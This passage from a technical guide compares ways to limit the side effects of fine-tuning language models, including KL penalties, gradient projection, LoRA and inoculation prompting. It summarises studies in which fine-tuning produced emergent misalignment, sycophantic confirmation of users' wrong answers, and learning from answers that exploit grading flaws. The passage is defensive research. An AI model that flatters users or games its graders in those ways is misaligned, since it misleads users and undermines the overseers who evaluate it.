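By default, the replay batch in these experiments was a quarter the size of the fine-tuning batch. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so a KL penalty of this size adds about a third to the computation for training, plus whatever is needed to generate the text. Replay can also save time because it lets developers use a high learning rate without much forgetting. Without replay, they may need a low rate, and training at a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many steps.

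Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and only the Verilog test used a model with a billion. Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare, as the English and Spanish experiments showed. Text that a model writes without a prompt probably contains few dangerous requests, so a developer who wants to preserve refusals should add such requests, with the base model's replies, to the replay data.

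### Penalties on parameters and on outputs

An ℓ2 penalty increases the fine-tuning loss by λ/2 times the squared distance between the model's parameters and their starting values, θ0. It needs no extra data and very little computation, but it treats a harmless parameter change the same as a harmful one of equal size. A penalty on outputs instead measures how much the model's answers change on prompts the developer chose. For a language model, this is usually KL(base‖fine-tuned), averaged over those prompts.

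The removal firm's three-parameter model shows the difference. Its parameters are the box charge, the stair charge, and a surcharge for jobs without stairs. The firm wants to raise the price of job A from 2 to 3 and keep job B at 3 and job C at 1.

| Training | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 2 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Penalty on changes to job B's price | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |

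As before, the ℓ2 penalty weakens the correction as much as it weakens the side effect. The output penalty keeps job B's price fixed and still corrects job A, partly by lowering the stair charge. That makes job C too cheap, because the penalty doesn't include job C and so doesn't hold its price at 1.

The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the KL penalty that is computed on the fine-tuning data. This needs no extra examples, but it penalises the change the developer wants as well as any side effects that appear on the same prompts. According to the paper, the penalty takes little extra memory with LoRA, because switching off the adapter gives the base model's outputs.

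If the Piggyback Hypothesis is right, a developer could apply the penalty only to the chat template's markers, which should interfere less with learning than penalizing every token of the answer.

### Gradient projection

Gradient projection, the method behind GEM, removes the part of the fine-tuning gradient, g_S, that lies along the gradient on some protected data, g_P:

g′ = g_S − [ (g_S · g_P) / (g_P · g_P) ] · g_P

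In the earlier forecasting example, the gradients are g_S = (3, 4) and g_P = (−2, 1). Their inner product is −2, and g_P · g_P is 5, so the projected gradient is (3, 4) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (2.2, 4.4). It is perpendicular to g_P, so to first order, a small step no longer raises the protected loss. Its inner product with the fine-tuning gradient is 24.2, compared with 25 for the original gradient, so the projected step keeps 96.8% of the original's first-order progress on the task.

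Now suppose the loss on a third set of prompts has the gradient (4, −3). With a learning rate of 0.01, the first-order changes are as follows.

| Step | Fine-tuning loss | Protected loss | Loss on the third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.25 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Projected | −0.242 | 0 | +0.044 |

The projection prevented a small harm on the protected data but caused a larger one on the third set. The calculation never used the third set's gradient, so it could not have avoided this.

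Projecting against a single average gradient doesn't prevent the loss from rising on individual prompts either. If (−2, 1) is the average of (−6, 2) for one prompt and (2, 0) for another, the projected step raises the loss on the first prompt by 0.044 and lowers it on the second by the same amount.

Projection slows fine-tuning more when the two gradients conflict strongly. It keeps a share of the progress equal to 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them, so a cosine of −0.9 leaves only 19%. The developer must also keep recomputing the protected gradient, because curvature changes it as the parameters move. Even within one step, projection removes only the first-order harm, so if the protected loss has a curvature of 10 in every direction, as in the earlier example, that loss still rises by about 0.012.

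The optimiser can also undo the projection. Adam's first steps depend on the signs of the gradient's components, which are (1, 1) both before and after the projection, so Adam would take almost the same harmful step either way.

### Seven methods with limited protective data

In practice, a developer rarely has protective examples for every situation that matters. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods under this restriction in *Selective Generalization* (2025). They allowed themselves a protective dataset less than a quarter the size of the training set, which didn't cover all the situations where misbehaviour might appear. They compared:

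- mixing the protective examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on the protective examples
- a penalty on changes to the model's internal states for those examples
- gradient projection
- direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
- O-LoRA, which keeps the adapters for different tasks perpendicular
- SafeLoRA

The first experiment tested whether a method could confine a behaviour to one context. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, aiming for it to give bad advice about medicine but behave well on every other subject. The protective data was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

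Mixing these examples into the training data taught the model to behave well on them, but it still misbehaved on other questions. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent this made the model worse at the task it was meant to learn. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than the more sophisticated methods, and longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further. An independent study of the same medical data reportedly also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing. Mixing in a more diverse set of safety examples also worked better than mixing in the original 300.

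The second experiment trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters on harmless arithmetic. In some prompts, the user asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In others, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always right, so the training data contained no examples of the model disagreeing with a user.

After training, the model was better at finding common divisors and at related problems that weren't in the training data. It also became more sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers even when it gave the right answer to the same question asked plainly. The sycophancy spread to other maths and, to a lesser extent, to questions about capital cities and medicine.

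The researchers used protective data that showed the model rejecting false claims about capital cities. These examples didn't prevent sycophancy about common divisors; only examples about common divisors did. Results varied a lot between runs, so this experiment is weaker evidence for ranking the methods. SafeLoRA did poorly, perhaps because it protects the direction in which instruction training moved the weights. That direction may help preserve refusals, but instruction training may itself make models more sycophantic.

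A simpler experiment shows that the amount of protective data matters. The researchers taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points according to a rule, with a trigger word from one of seven categories in each prompt. They then reversed two of the colours for words about positive emotions. The model learned the change, but its accuracy on the other six categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples with one trigger word from another category restored the old rule for that word but did little for the rest. Using five words from that category also improved accuracy in categories missing from the added data. The model seems to have memorised the single word as an exception but learned something more general from five.

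In the talk *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, Clarke (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on limited alignment data can't prevent spillover. Clarke found several methods that make better use of such data, including a new one called Steering Weights, but the abstract gives no figures for how well they work.

### LoRA

LoRA saves memory, and many developers hope it also limits side effects. In the largest of these comparisons, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on code or maths. It measured forgetting as the fall in the model's average score on three tests of common sense and science.

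LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when trained on 20 billion tokens of Python code, but it also learned less. Full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on a coding test and 54.5% on non-coding tests, while LoRA with a rank of 256 scored 22.4% and 61.7%. Full fine-tuning needed only 4 billion tokens to reach a coding score similar to LoRA's, but LoRA still forgot less when the two methods were compared at equal coding scores. When the training data was coding instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the coding test, 49.8% against 49.7%, and again forgot less.

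The result was the opposite for maths. After training on mathematical web pages, the best scores on school maths problems were 29.3% with full fine-tuning and 20.3% with LoRA, with about the same amount of forgetting. Full fine-tuning also had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting when the training data was maths instructions.

A lower LoRA rank generally reduces both learning and forgetting, so developers can use the rank to adjust how much the model changes. The rank limits the form of the change, whether or not the change is harmful. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA settings, which may explain why LoRA learns less on hard tasks. Marek and colleagues' maths experiment showed that LoRA doesn't always protect the model from degradation. Forgetting with LoRA is common enough that *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better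 Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) lists several methods designed to reduce it.

One advantage of LoRA is that a developer can switch the adapter off for requests unrelated to the new task, and the base model will then answer them exactly as it did before fine-tuning. This works only if the system can identify those requests.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use inoculation prompting when they know which bad trait the training data might teach. They add a system prompt asking for that trait to every training example, then leave the prompt out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered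 in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals.

They also trained the model on an even mixture of Spanish and French answers. Without inoculation, it answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the Spanish inoculation prompt to only the Spanish training examples, the model reliably answered in French.

For emergent misalignment, they tested the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on datasets of insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and unusual tastes in art and music. The last dataset contains nothing harmful, but training on it also made models misaligned. The prompt greatly reduced misalignment for all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The measurements came from 100 answers to each of eight questions, with three training runs per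 setting.

The prompt probably works by making the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the residuals, as a request for a security class may do. To check this, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that another, Alice, writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so the explanation is incomplete.

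The prompt has to describe the trait it is meant to suppress. A prompt about subtle errors in code reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil. The method is therefore hard to use against a side effect that nobody has anticipated.

Inoculation also doesn't remove the trait. The inoculated models still gave misaligned answers in very rare cases under normal conditions, and some system prompts easily brought the misalignment back, including one that only described the model as a writer of code. Inoculating against one trait can affect another. For example, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capital letters less well when the prompt targeted Spanish. All of these experiments used SFT, so they don't show whether the method works in reinforcement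 learning.

A developer who can't describe the problem well in a prompt could try concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The developer must first identify the directions that represent those concepts, but the training data doesn't need to change. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* presents the method and reports success on three tasks, including emergent misalignment.

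### Choosing a method

1. Keep a copy of the base model, and reserve some test prompts on subjects that the protective data leaves out.
2. Run a pilot at several learning rates and save checkpoints. Use the earliest checkpoint that has learned enough of the task, and stop there if its side effects are acceptable. An adaptive learning rate is another option at this stage.
3. If general skills have declined, add about 1% of varied pre-training text. If that text isn't available, use text from the base model with a KL penalty. Where the training answers came from another model, consider on-policy training.
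4. If a particular skill or behaviour is still getting worse, apply a KL penalty to varied prompts that closely resemble the ones at risk. Try several strengths and compare the results at equal gain on the new task.
5. If the training data teaches a trait that is easy to describe, try an inoculation prompt, and test the finished model with many different system prompts.
6. If every setting that prevents the damage also prevents the learning, the model may lack capacity or the two tasks may conflict. A larger model may help with the first problem. For the second, use a separate model or a LoRA adapter that is active only for the new task.
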